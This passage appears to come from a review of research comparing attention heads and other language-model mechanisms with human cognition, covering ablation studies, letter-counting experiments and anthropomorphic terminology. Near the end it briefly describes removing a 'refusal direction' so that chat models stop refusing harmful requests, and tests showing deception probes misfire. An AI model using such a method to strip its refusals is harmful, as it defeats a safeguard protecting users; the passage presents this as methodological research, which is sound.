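The stew result may not show that people reason badly. Readers usually assume that a story mentions something for a reason. Someone who turns on a stove when there is stew on the table is probably about to heat the stew, whereas few people heat a cup of coffee that way. A reader who infers this is sensitive to content but is also reasoning sensibly about what Ali wants.

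Several problems in the main set have debatable answers too. In one, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close to him, and the official answer is that it is still close to him, which only about 10% of people chose. In another, Ali bumps a wine glass and the wine spills on the floor. The official answer is that the glass was on the floor, but 73% of people answered that it was on the table, which makes at least as much sense.

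The answer key also seems to contain outright mistakes. In the key, a painting on Ali's right is still on his right after it moves right, but a painting on his left also ends up on his right after it moves left. The 30% of people who chose "right" in the second case counted as correct.

Such items can make common sense shared by people and models look like a shared weakness. A model that interprets the sentences as people do will get the same questions "wrong". Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group and found that people who had missed a question had 3.84 times the odds of missing it again, and that people defended their wrong answers. This shows that they weren't guessing, but they would also behave this way if they had understood the question differently from its writers.

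This explanation does not account for all the errors. A box east of Ali stays east of him when he turns around, but only 36% of people got that right.

### Sorting heads by what they respond to

To find out what makes models' answers agree with people's, Studdiford and Lupyan used activation patching to sort attention heads into two kinds. Content-sensitive heads respond to details that should not affect the answer, such as whether the object is a painting or a statue. Abstraction-sensitive heads respond to the relation that determines the answer, such as "North of" or "South of".

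One problem is "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali." The researchers wrote three variants that replace the painting with a vase, a plant or a statue, which leaves the answer unchanged, and three that replace north with south, east or west, which changes it. They then patched each head's output from a variant into the original problem and recorded how much the correct answer's lead shrank.

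The full set contained 2,730 pairs, each with an original and a variant. A head's content score is the average fall for the object variants, and its abstraction score is the average fall for the direction variants. The researchers ranked heads by the difference between the two scores. A head with a content score of 0.8 and an abstraction score of 0.1 has a difference of 0.7, so it would rank high as content-sensitive.

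To cover 15 models, the researchers estimated these effects from each head's direct contribution to the logits of the two answers. This estimate leaves out a head's effects through later heads, but they report that it closely matched the results of removing heads.

The paper's scores average rises and falls together, so opposite changes can cancel out. If swapping in a vase lowers the lead by 2 on one problem and raises it by 2 on another, the head responds strongly to content but has a content score of 0. Conversely, a head with a content score of 0 and an abstraction score of −1 has a difference of 1, so it would rank as more content-sensitive than the head in the earlier example. Using the size of each change regardless of its direction would avoid both problems.

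### Removing each kind of head

Studdiford and Lupyan then set increasing numbers of a model's heads to zero, up to half of them, and measured how well the model's leads still correlated with human accuracy. Removing content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation most. After their removal, gemma-4-12b's correlation was on average about 0.20 lower than after removing abstraction-sensitive heads and 0.21 lower than after removing random heads. Across 15 models, these gaps were 0.14 and 0.12. On the problems that differed only in the noun, gemma-4-12b's gaps were 0.45 and 0.61.

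Some of the drop in agreement with human answers may be due to the models losing ability when content-sensitive heads are removed. Averaged over the 15 models, removing these heads lowered the right answer's lead more than removing either of the other kinds.

In gemma-4-12b itself, however, removing random heads lowered the lead more than removing content-sensitive heads did, but left the model's answers closer to people's than the content-sensitive removal did. General damage can't explain this difference, which is the study's best evidence that content-sensitive heads specifically contribute to the human-like pattern, though it comes from only one model.

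A head's position in the network may also matter. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive heads, and the random heads could come from any layer. In Pinier and colleagues' pattern-completion study, comparing heads from similar layers reversed one of the main results. Studdiford and Lupyan report no such comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The outputs of content-sensitive heads also predicted human accuracy on held-out problems better than those of abstraction-sensitive heads. The advantage was small but remained after controlling for problem category, GPT-2's surprisal and word frequency.

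### Do people match patterns too?

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. In pattern matching, as they use the term, the whole situation cues a response, including details that an abstract model of the world would ignore as irrelevant. They accept that people can also reason abstractly, since a person who gets the painting problem wrong can step back and see the mistake.

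The evidence about models is causal because researchers can remove attention heads from them. No equivalent intervention is possible in people, so the evidence about them is entirely behavioural. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't examine human representations directly. They infer that people's errors are consistent, that a model predicts them, and that content-sensitive heads make the model's answers resemble people's.

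On the problems that differ only in the noun, removing the model's sensitivity to nouns was almost certain to reduce its agreement with people, however people reason. A model that ignored the noun would give the same answer for coffee and stew, so it could not reproduce the difference between 79% and under 1%. People's answers had already shown that the noun affects them. The ablation identifies the heads through which it affects the model.

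An effect of the noun doesn't necessarily show pattern matching either, because someone who pictured the kitchen in detail and reasoned about causes and intentions would also treat stew and coffee differently. Adding a sentence saying that Ali leaves the stew on the table could separate these explanations. If people then said that the stew would get colder, they would have been reasoning about Ali's plans. If they still said "warmer", the association between stew and stoves would be a better explanation.

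Training can also explain the resemblance. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so they can pick up human errors whatever process caused them in people.

DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, but both resembled people less than weaker models did. Perhaps better models stop matching patterns and start using an abstract model of the world. Studdiford and Lupyan say they couldn't inspect these models and so can't draw strong conclusions, but they think the simplest explanation is that the models still match patterns and have also learned to form abstractions that suit the task. This is possible, but they did not test it. Other researchers could test it on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public.

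DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its reasoning was longer on problems that people found harder. The same problems may therefore be difficult for both people and the model, even though the model usually solves them.

Research on logic puzzles shows that a human-like error in a model can have a quite different cause. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", which is valid although its conclusion is false. Qwen2.5-32B recognised valid arguments 100% of the time when the conclusion was true but 61% when it was false. It recognised invalid arguments 98% of the time when the conclusion was false but 68% when it was true. The two gaps average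 0.348 on a scale where 1 would mean that the truth of the conclusion alone determined the verdict.

To find the cause, they averaged the model's internal vectors for arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. They did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two directions were similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64, while directions for two unrelated distinctions had cosine similarities of at most 0.17 in absolute value. Adding the "true" direction to the model's internal vectors could change its verdict from invalid to valid.

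In this case the model confuses one general property with another, and the error would occur with any noun that makes the conclusion true. Heads that respond to a particular noun are a different mechanism, although both would produce an effect of content in behaviour. We can't determine from the answers alone which of these mechanisms, if either, people share.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias from 0.348 to 0.096 in this model and from 0.213 to 0.014 in the newer Qwen3-14B.

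### Counting letters

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) examined in more detail what changes when a model reasons in text. The researchers showed models one letter per turn of a conversation, then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. After the same conversation, the model either answered directly or first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers call thinking.

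An ideal solution needs only a running total. If the targets are A and B, it adds 1 for every A and subtracts 1 for every B. The sign of the total gives the answer, and each target letter counts equally wherever it appears.

To measure how much each position really counted, the researchers fitted a regression over up to 200 sequences per model and condition:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + error

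Here y is the model's final score for A minus its score for B, and xᵢ is 1 if letter i is an A and −1 if it is a B. In the version that included other letters as distractors, those letters count as 0. The constant b captures any general preference for one answer. The integration weight wᵢ measures how far a letter at position i moves the model's preference. Because there are many weights and few sequences, the fitting procedure penalises large weights to reduce overfitting.

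Suppose a short sequence is A, A, A, B, B. With a weight of 0.4 on every letter, the sum is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, which correctly favours A. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, so the last two letters outweigh the first three.

Averaged over seven models, the weights for direct answers looked much like the second case. They had a small peak at the first letter, stayed low through most of the sequence and rose steeply at the end. The direct answers scored about as well as guessing on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. They got worse with longer sequences, even though the researchers increased the winning letter's lead in the count in proportion to the length.

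After thinking, the models did much better and the weights were nearly equal across positions. The weights were also larger overall, but that partly reflects more decisive answers, so how they vary across positions is more informative than their size. Thinking made a similar difference at 20 and 60 letters and with distractors. The reasoning got much longer as the number of letters grew.

### Attention at the last step

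Xue and colleagues also recorded attention at the final answer in four of the models. They used separate trials to select the heads that attended most to the letters. For direct answers, these heads attended mainly to the last letter, with a smaller peak at the first. This pattern resembles the integration weights, so someone who saw only the direct answers might conclude that attention explained the uneven weighting.

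The results after thinking show why that inference isn't safe. The weights became nearly equal, but attention at the final answer stayed on the ends of the sequence. A letter in the middle affected the answer about as much as the last letter did, but it received far less attention.

This is possible because attention at the last step doesn't include what the model attended to earlier. In the examples Xue and colleagues published, the model went through the letters in order during its reasoning, wrote down counts, and then attended partly to those counts when it gave the final answer. The twelfth letter can affect the answer by changing a count, even if the model pays almost no attention to the letter itself when answering. The published attention curves also omit attention to the written counts, because they include only the original letters and rescale their shares to sum to 1. The localization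 heads in image models likewise picked out the evidence during the reasoning, not when the model answered.

Attention to the last letter is ambiguous even in direct answers. Earlier layers could have stored a running total there, just as the full stop in the Marta's bakery example stored the gist of a sentence. The final answer might attend to the last letter for that total or only for the letter itself. The attention map would look the same in both cases, but the integration weights would differ.

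The weights show which letters affected the answer, but not how. Direct answers may be poor because the model never forms a total or because it forms one and doesn't use it. Xue and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because the models wrote new counts during their reasoning. They acknowledge that they can't exclude the second, since they didn't check whether the models' internal vectors contained a running total. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced failures on another simple counting task to information taking the wrong route through the model, which fits the second explanation better.

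It is also unproven that the written counts determine the answer. The published examples are illustrations, although Xue and colleagues say most other trials they inspected looked similar. They suggest altering the counts to see whether the answer changes, which would test this more directly than any attention map.

### The comparison with people

Xue and colleagues say that people and animals do this kind of counting automatically, while models need to think. They acknowledge that they collected no human data, so the contrast relies entirely on earlier research.

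That research found that people weight evidence unevenly. *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* (Keung, Hagen and Wilson, 2020) reports a similar experiment that Wilson had run with human participants, and presents a model of the results. In the experiment, 133 people heard 20 clicks in one second, each in the left or right ear, and judged which ear had received more. A regression much like the one for letters estimated how much each click influenced the judgment.

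Only 12% of people weighted the clicks evenly. Another 53% gave the most weight to clicks in the middle, and 31% to clicks at the beginning. Only 4% gave the most weight to clicks at the end, as the models did in their direct answers. The uneven weighting accounted for about 27% of people's errors.

Most people also depart from the ideal rule, but usually in a different way from the models. But there is no single human pattern to compare the models with. Keung and colleagues cite studies in which people favoured recent evidence and one in which highly trained people weighted all the evidence evenly. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, people comparing brightness levels gave more weight to early evidence in short trials.

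The tasks differ in whether people can count, which could affect the result. Nobody can count 20 clicks in a second, so people have to rely on an overall impression. With letters on a screen, a person could keep a tally, which would be more like a model's thinking before it answers than like its direct answers. A fair comparison with direct answers would have to prevent people from counting.

People and models also had different amounts of practice. Xue and colleagues let models play ten games in one conversation and told them after each whether they had been right. The models' direct answers became less accurate and more confident, and the weight on the last letter grew. But the conversation also got longer, which alone could have caused the decline. People in the click experiment completed about 750 trials each, and most still weighted the clicks unevenly, so ten games are weak evidence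 that people learn to weight evidence evenly and models don't.

Even a perfect match between the two sets of weights wouldn't show that the same mechanism produced both. In Keung and colleagues' model, old evidence gradually fades, which favours late clicks, while growing inhibition dampens the response to new evidence, which favours early clicks. Suppose fading multiplies the effects of four successive clicks by 0.50, 0.63, 0.79 and 1.00, and inhibition multiplies them by 1.00, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The combined weights are 0.50, 0.57, 0.47 and 0.40, with a peak near the middle. A standard rival model, in which a noisy total drifts towards one answer or the other, fitted people's choices equally well. Because both models fit the same human choices, those choices can't show that a transformer shares either process.

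The letter study and the study of everyday problems have complementary strengths. Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and models the same everyday questions, so they could measure agreement directly. But they had no independent standard for how much a noun should matter, and some of their right answers are debatable. The letter task has definite right answers and a known proper weight for every letter. But it measures distance from an ideal rule, and a person and a model can be equally far from that rule in opposite directions.

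Researchers could combine the two designs by showing people the same letter sequences, too quickly for them to keep a tally, and estimating a weight for each position. They could then compare each person's weights with those behind the models' direct answers. If both favoured the last letters, the researchers could give people a second task between the final letter and the answer, which should weaken this preference if it comes from items still fresh in memory. For the models, they could insert unrelated text at the same point and test whether the preference for recent letters changes in the same way.

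## When a model component may be described in the language of human thought

Researchers usually name attention heads after what they think the heads do, and many of the names come from psychology. "Retrieval head" conveniently summarizes some measurements, but it also suggests a similarity to human memory that researchers may not have tested. The same is true of the word "attention".

### What "attention" means in psychology

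In psychology, attention is the selection of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. Psychologists need the concept because people can't fully process everything that reaches their senses. Someone following one conversation at a party takes in little of the others. A stimulus can capture attention, as a gunshot does, or a person can direct it, as when looking for a friend in a crowd.

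A transformer's attention partly resembles this. Because a head's weights sum to 1, more weight for one token means less for the rest. The weights also depend on the query, so the same text can produce different selections at different positions.

But this trade-off exists only within a single head. A token that gets almost no weight in one head remains available to other heads and later layers, so it isn't missed the way a listener misses the other conversations at the party. People can also be more or less attentive overall, while a head always distributes the same total attention.

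In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) doubt that the transformer operation called attention is attention in the ordinary sense, and they show why we can't settle questions about the mind from its name. They consider the idea that a chat message gives a model reasons, and that it responds to them by shifting its attention. On the philosophical account they use, attention can be rational or irrational only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. An employer attends irrationally if a conclusion drawn from prejudice makes them look only at certain parts of a CV, whereas turning towards a gunshot is neither rational nor irrational. To apply this account to a transformer, we would already have to know whether it makes inferences, which is what the appeal to attention was supposed to show.

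In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised what he called wishful mnemonics. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* explains these as intuitive names, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, for parts of a program that nobody has shown to understand anything or have a goal. One simple test for such a name is to replace it with a meaningless code and see what the evidence still supports. "Attention weight" is acceptable as the name of a number in a formula, but the name is not evidence that the model was concentrating.

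*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts known heads into four stages of human problem solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing an answer. The survey states that the role of a head, "as its name suggests, is quite analogous to the functions of the human brain". The name is not evidence of that. The sorting isn't either, because almost anything a head does to help answer a question could go under one of the four stages. The scheme is useful for organising findings, but it doesn't test whether models work like people.

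### Eight human functions in *Cognitive Mirrors*

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for heads that serve eight human functions: retrieval from the text, recall of knowledge, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 750 questions from five datasets and had GPT-4o split each one into steps, giving every step one of the eight labels.
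2. Three annotators checked the splits and the labels, which left 570 questions with 3,402 steps.
3. Six open models answered the steps, with the earlier steps and answers in the prompt. The researchers recorded each head's output at up to five important tokens of the answer.
4. They trained a probe, which is a classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to predict the label of each step.
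5. They ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the probe's score for a label, then scaled the outputs of the top heads to almost zero.

One question asks for the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount. Finding the $80 and the 45% in the question counts as retrieval, and working out the $36 discount and the $44 price counts as calculation.

The probes labelled 75 to 85% of test steps correctly, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models organise their reasoning "in a manner akin to human cognition".

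The best argument for using the language of human thought starts from the finding that, in most tests, removing the labeled heads did much more harm than removing the same number of random heads. This was true in three families of models. The labels didn't guarantee this result, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, in which case removing the heads should do no special harm. Ma and colleagues also tested whether retrieval heads matter more for retrieval than for recall, and whether recall heads matter more for recall than for retrieval. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed much the same after each removal.

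| Model | Heads removed | Retrieval steps | Recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mattered mainly for its own kind of step. A model in which every head did a bit of everything would not show this. In Llama, removing recall heads barely affected retrieval, but removing retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than removing the recall heads did. (A second measure, of how similar the answers were, still favoured the recall heads.)

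Other results are less specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, 80% of calculations stayed much the same when the calculation heads were removed, compared with 70% when random heads were removed. On 100 mathematical word problems, removing the calculation heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 82 to 38, but the researchers report no comparison with random heads for this test. Strengthening either the calculation heads or the semantic heads raised the score to 84. The researchers also don't report matching the random heads by layer, although they found retrieval heads mostly in the middle layers and calculation heads more often in later ones.

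### Did the study find the categories or supply them?

These problems concern how specialised the heads are. The comparison with human cognition has a more basic problem, because the probe could only assign the eight labels it was given. It couldn't have revealed a ninth function or shown that two of the eight are the same. If the researchers had labelled the steps by school subject, the probe would probably have identified "geography heads", and removing them might well have hurt answers about geography.

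The labels may also reflect the form of the answer instead of the kind of thinking. A calculation usually produces a number, a retrieval step repeats words from the question, and a decision selects one of the listed options. The probe used the heads' outputs while the model was producing these answers, so it could have learned to recognise their form.

Ma and colleagues found that the heads for inference, logical reasoning and decision-making cluster together, and compare this to overlapping brain regions. But their instructions to GPT-4o define both inference and logical reasoning as drawing conclusions according to rules of logic. Similar labels would produce similar rankings of heads in any system. The instructions also describe knowledge recall as "corresponding to the memory head", a term from earlier research on transformers, so at least one of the supposedly human categories came partly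 from the study of models.

A third parallel with people is that damage to early steps impairs later ones. When the researchers removed retrieval or recall heads throughout a question, later decisions became much worse. But the later steps depend on the earlier answers, since nobody can calculate a 45% discount without first finding the 45%. A pocket calculator given the wrong input would show the same hierarchy.

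Finally, the study has no data on people solving the problems. The annotators judged whether the steps followed natural human reasoning. Their judgments show that the steps made sense to them, but not that people's minds divide the work this way.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the list of functions in advance, gave each step only one label and assumed that each head has one function. A fairer test would compare the eight labels with rival schemes, such as labelling heads by the form of the answer. If heads chosen for "the answer is a number" were just as important for arithmetic as the calculation heads, the human label would add nothing. The study is good evidence that some heads matter more for finding material in the question than for recalling facts, which fits the earlier work on retrieval heads, but it is not evidence that the models are organised like people.

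### Why similarity doesn't prove a shared process

Suppose that researchers did collect human data and that it matched the heads closely. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this still wouldn't be enough. They reconstruct an argument that they find throughout research comparing networks with brains:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
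2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, it does what humans do.

The argument is logically valid, but its first premise is false, and researchers don't act as if they believe it. If it were true, a model that clearly doesn't do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Some image classifiers match people well on ordinary photographs but label a panda as a gibbon after changes too small to see. Researchers usually say that such a model needs different training or a better design, and nobody concludes that the match on ordinary photographs wasn't real.

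Whether a model correlates with human data more plausibly depends on whether it does what humans do than the reverse. A model that does what humans do should correlate with human data, but concluding from a correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, transformers and recurrent networks both favoured the token that came next in a list.

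One might reply that scientists rarely prove anything by deduction, and that a wet street is still evidence of rain. Guest and Martin don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. A match is stronger evidence of a shared process the less often it would occur without one.

For example, suppose we start with a 20% chance that a head and human readers share a process, and that a shared process would produce a match 90% of the time. If different processes would also produce a match 60% of the time, then after seeing one, the probability of a shared process is

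(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

The match raises the probability that the model and human processes correspond only from 20% to 27%. If different processes produced a match just 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 69%. Simple baselines matter so much because they help show how easily a match can occur without a shared process. When a map of where people usually look in photographs matches their gaze better than a captioning model does, a match with gaze is easy to get.

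### When several explanations fit the same network

Comparing processes also requires knowing which process the model uses. Researchers often describe it by finding a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, and working out what its components compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this method gives a single answer.

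They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either is true.

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test each algorithm, they changed the network's internal values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.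 Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, so language models, which learn many tasks, might be less ambiguous than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to transformers, but they argue that anyone who thinks this ambiguity disappears in large models should show why.

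They also discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique so long as it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but less helpful for comparing a model with people. If a person solves XOR by checking for "one but not both", one account of the network would match that person's method and another would not, yet both would count as correct under this view.

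*Cognitive Mirrors* has a related ambiguity, because its choice of heads depended on which tokens of the answer the researchers used. Removing 50 retrieval heads chosen using the first token left 89% of Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval answers much the same, compared with 12% when the 50 heads were chosen using all the tokens. At most one of these sets can be the model's retrieval heads.

### Dismissing a mechanism because it isn't human

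Caution about describing models in human terms can lead to the opposite mistake of holding them to human standards without justification. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this anthropocentric bias and distinguish it from anthropomorphic bias, which is attributing human qualities to models without justification.

The first, mechanistic chauvinism, is assuming that a model isn't really competent because it solves a problem differently from people. If a model has learned a general method of addition, it can add, even if no human uses that method. Memorising a huge table of sums would not be enough, because the model would fail on any sum outside the table. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, not on whether it resembles a human one.

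In the example of Marta's bakery, head C is therefore flawed because it fails when the sentence changes, not because it differs from a human reader. Head D's method is sound if it reliably leads to the right city, even if a full stop seems an odd reason for choosing it.

However, whether a method is sound and whether people use it are separate questions. A transformer's method of addition could be perfectly general and still be useless as a model of how children add, and it isn't chauvinistic to say so.

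Millière and Rathkopf call the second form auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. In one case they describe, people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Asking a model which of two sentences is more grammatical can also underestimate its competence, compared with checking which sentence it gives a higher probability. The models that counted letters badly until they could reason in text may be another example.

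Differences in test conditions also limit what a mismatch shows. By Guest and Martin's logic, a model that works as people do should produce similar data, so a mismatch should be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than a match is for one, provided the people and the model faced comparable conditions. If the people had practice and the model didn't, the practice may explain the mismatch.

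Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside models to settle such cases, but they warn that researchers can project human ideas there too. Researchers can find a circuit that looks meaningful but contributes little to what the network does.

### How common are human terms, and do they help?

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often research papers use human-like wording. Their method takes a sentence about a "model", "system" or "network", hides that term and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit in its place:

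score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A score above 0 means that a human pronoun fits better than "it". An abstract counted as human-like if at least one sentence scored above 0. Among computer science papers posted online, the share of human-like abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate collection of papers on language processing, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Interpretability was one of the topics with the highest rates in that collection.

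The score measures wording, which may not reflect what a researcher believes. For example, a researcher can write that a model "knows" something and mean only that a probe can detect it. An abstract with many sentences about a model is also more likely to count as human-like. The figures show that human-like wording is common and growing, but they don't measure how often it leads to a false conclusion.

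Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human terms make complex systems easier to think about and have let researchers borrow productive ideas from psychology. They count having models reason step by step among the successes, and argue only that the field relies too much on thinking in human terms. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine research on human-like failures such as deception. They likewise grant that intuitive terms help researchers see what to look for.

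The research on reading supports this defence. Cue-based retrieval theory gave Ryu and Lewis a reason to measure how diffuse a head's attention is, which few people would have thought to do without a theory of human memory. Millière and Rathkopf similarly treat human abilities as a starting template for a search, and say researchers should revise the template as they learn how the model works. A term from human psychology is useful when it suggests an experiment, and that experiment must be able to show that the term was wrong.

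### Working practices

One step toward describing a model in human terms is to define those terms by something observable, as Gottlieb and colleagues do for "association". They count a transition from one thought to another as associative if only repeated exposure or reward and punishment can directly change it, and giving reasons can't. For language models, they classify further training on text as repeated exposure, and training on human ratings as reward and punishment. In their view, chatting with a model doesn't count as giving it reasons, because chatting leaves the model's weights unchanged and so can't give it a new belief.

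Many readers will disagree with that last step, since a model that stops calling Baltimore the capital of Texas after a user corrects it seems to be responding to a reason. But Gottlieb and colleagues' explicit definition makes it clear that the disagreement is about whether a belief must be stored in the weights. If they had only said that models "merely associate", readers would have a less definite claim to dispute.

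A second practice is to label a component by what it measurably does. The survey by Zheng and colleagues includes the "Duplicate Head", which attends more to tokens that appear several times, and the "Previous Head", which attends to the token before the current one. Anyone with the attention weights can check these labels. The same survey includes the "Memory Head", which retrieves knowledge that the model acquired in training. Its name may lead readers to compare it with human memory, but the name is not evidence of a similarity. "Novelty head" and "integration weight" are also descriptive if readers take them only as names for what researchers measured.

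Researchers should also compare the chosen components with random ones. In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues did this by removing an equal number of random heads. Without that comparison, the 8.2% for retrieval would be hard to interpret. The comparison is stricter if the random heads come from the same layers as the chosen ones.

Causal checks should test whether a component does what its label implies and little else. Gupta and colleagues recommend a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues as an example to follow. Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in chat models' internal vectors that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. The stable scores matter as much as the change in refusals, because a badly damaged model might also stop refusing.

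Probes need a similar check. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on honest material, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a liar's lines and the translation of a deceptive sentence. The probes often classified this material as deceptive. They had evidently learned to detect something that tends to accompany deception, so calling them "deception probes" was unjustified. A similar test of the probes in *Cognitive Mirrors* could use calculations whose answers are words, or retrieval steps whose answers are numbers.

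The last practice is to state the level of the claim. Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and what causes the behaviour. They advise researchers to say in advance which they intend to show, and to weaken any conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Researchers should also state the limits of their scope, as Méloux and colleagues do when they write, "Our experiments focus on toy MLPs trained on toy tasks" (an MLP is a simple network without attention).

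By this standard, Ma and colleagues could have written that in six models, removing the heads that a probe associated with a type of step usually changed the answers to such steps more than removing random heads did. That is a useful causal claim about models. To add "akin to human cognition", they would need measurements of people working through the same steps and a linking hypothesis connecting those measurements to the heads.

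## Testing a model mechanism as a hypothesis about people

A mechanism found in a model can suggest what to look for in people, but it cannot show by itself how they think. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a mechanism first as a source of hypotheses. A model may use computations quite unlike those that produced its training data, so any claim about people needs independent evidence, such as a behavioural experiment.

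### Four stages of a comparison

Shah and colleagues divide the comparison of a model with people into four stages. They illustrate the stages with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing shape that completes the pattern in a grid.

1. Adapt the task. Other researchers had replaced each shape with digits for attributes such as type, size and colour, so that a language model could attempt the puzzles.
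2. State the linking hypothesis. One could propose, for instance, that people take longer over puzzles on which the model is less certain.
3. Compare the model with human data, looking at accuracy, response times and errors on puzzles of varying complexity.
4. Contrast different models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features the match depends on.

Each stage can go wrong. Representing a puzzle as digits may preserve its logic but remove the work of seeing which shapes belong together. At the third stage, a model can fit the data well on average and still fail in the one condition meant to distinguish two theories.

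The first three stages show at most that a model can reproduce human behaviour. Ablation belongs to the fourth, but most of the ablations described so far measured whether a model still got the answer right. To learn about people, researchers also need to measure whether the model still resembles them, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they removed heads and recalculated the correlation with human accuracy.

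### Choosing the link

Shah and colleagues discuss four common kinds of link.

| Quantity from the model | Assumed link to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal vectors | People find items with similar vectors more alike, or harder to tell apart | The result depends on the layer and the measure of similarity |
| Surprisal | People take longer to process less probable words | Estimates differ between models, layers and contexts |
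| Answers to a prompt | Given the same instructions, people and the model answer alike | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
| Reasoning text | Problems that lead to longer reasoning take people more time or effort | The text may not reflect what determined the answer |

Surprisal has the clearest theoretical basis. Von der Malsburg and Padó explain that researchers can use the same measure for people and transformers because they can assume both share the goal of predicting upcoming words. But human predictions are hard to observe. In a cloze task, people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word, and the share who give a word estimates its probability. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that this method does not work for improbable words. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 90%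 chance that none of 100 participants will supply it. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99%, so the task can hardly distinguish the two words.

Researchers therefore use a language model's probabilities in place of people's. If the fit is poor, the linking hypothesis may still be right, because the model may be a bad substitute. Garden-path sentences, for example, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", lead readers to a wrong interpretation and slow them down when it fails. Surprisal from many kinds of language model has failed to capture this effect, but the paper shows that at least one neural model can.

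Prompting comes closest to an ordinary psychology experiment, but it reveals only the outcome, and a tendency to answer "yes" can make a model look more human than it is. The length of a model's reasoning is more like a response time. However, some models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning, and then the length is a poor measure of the effort it took to find the answer.

An attention head's selection does not fit neatly into any row of the table. Shah and colleagues allow for links to a model's internal processing, and a head offers several:

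- The similarities between its outputs could match those between brain responses, as Pinier and colleagues tested.
- Its attention weights could match the time people spend looking at each word.
- The spread of its weights (attention entropy) could match reading difficulty.
- Its weight on a wrong candidate could match how often people choose that candidate.

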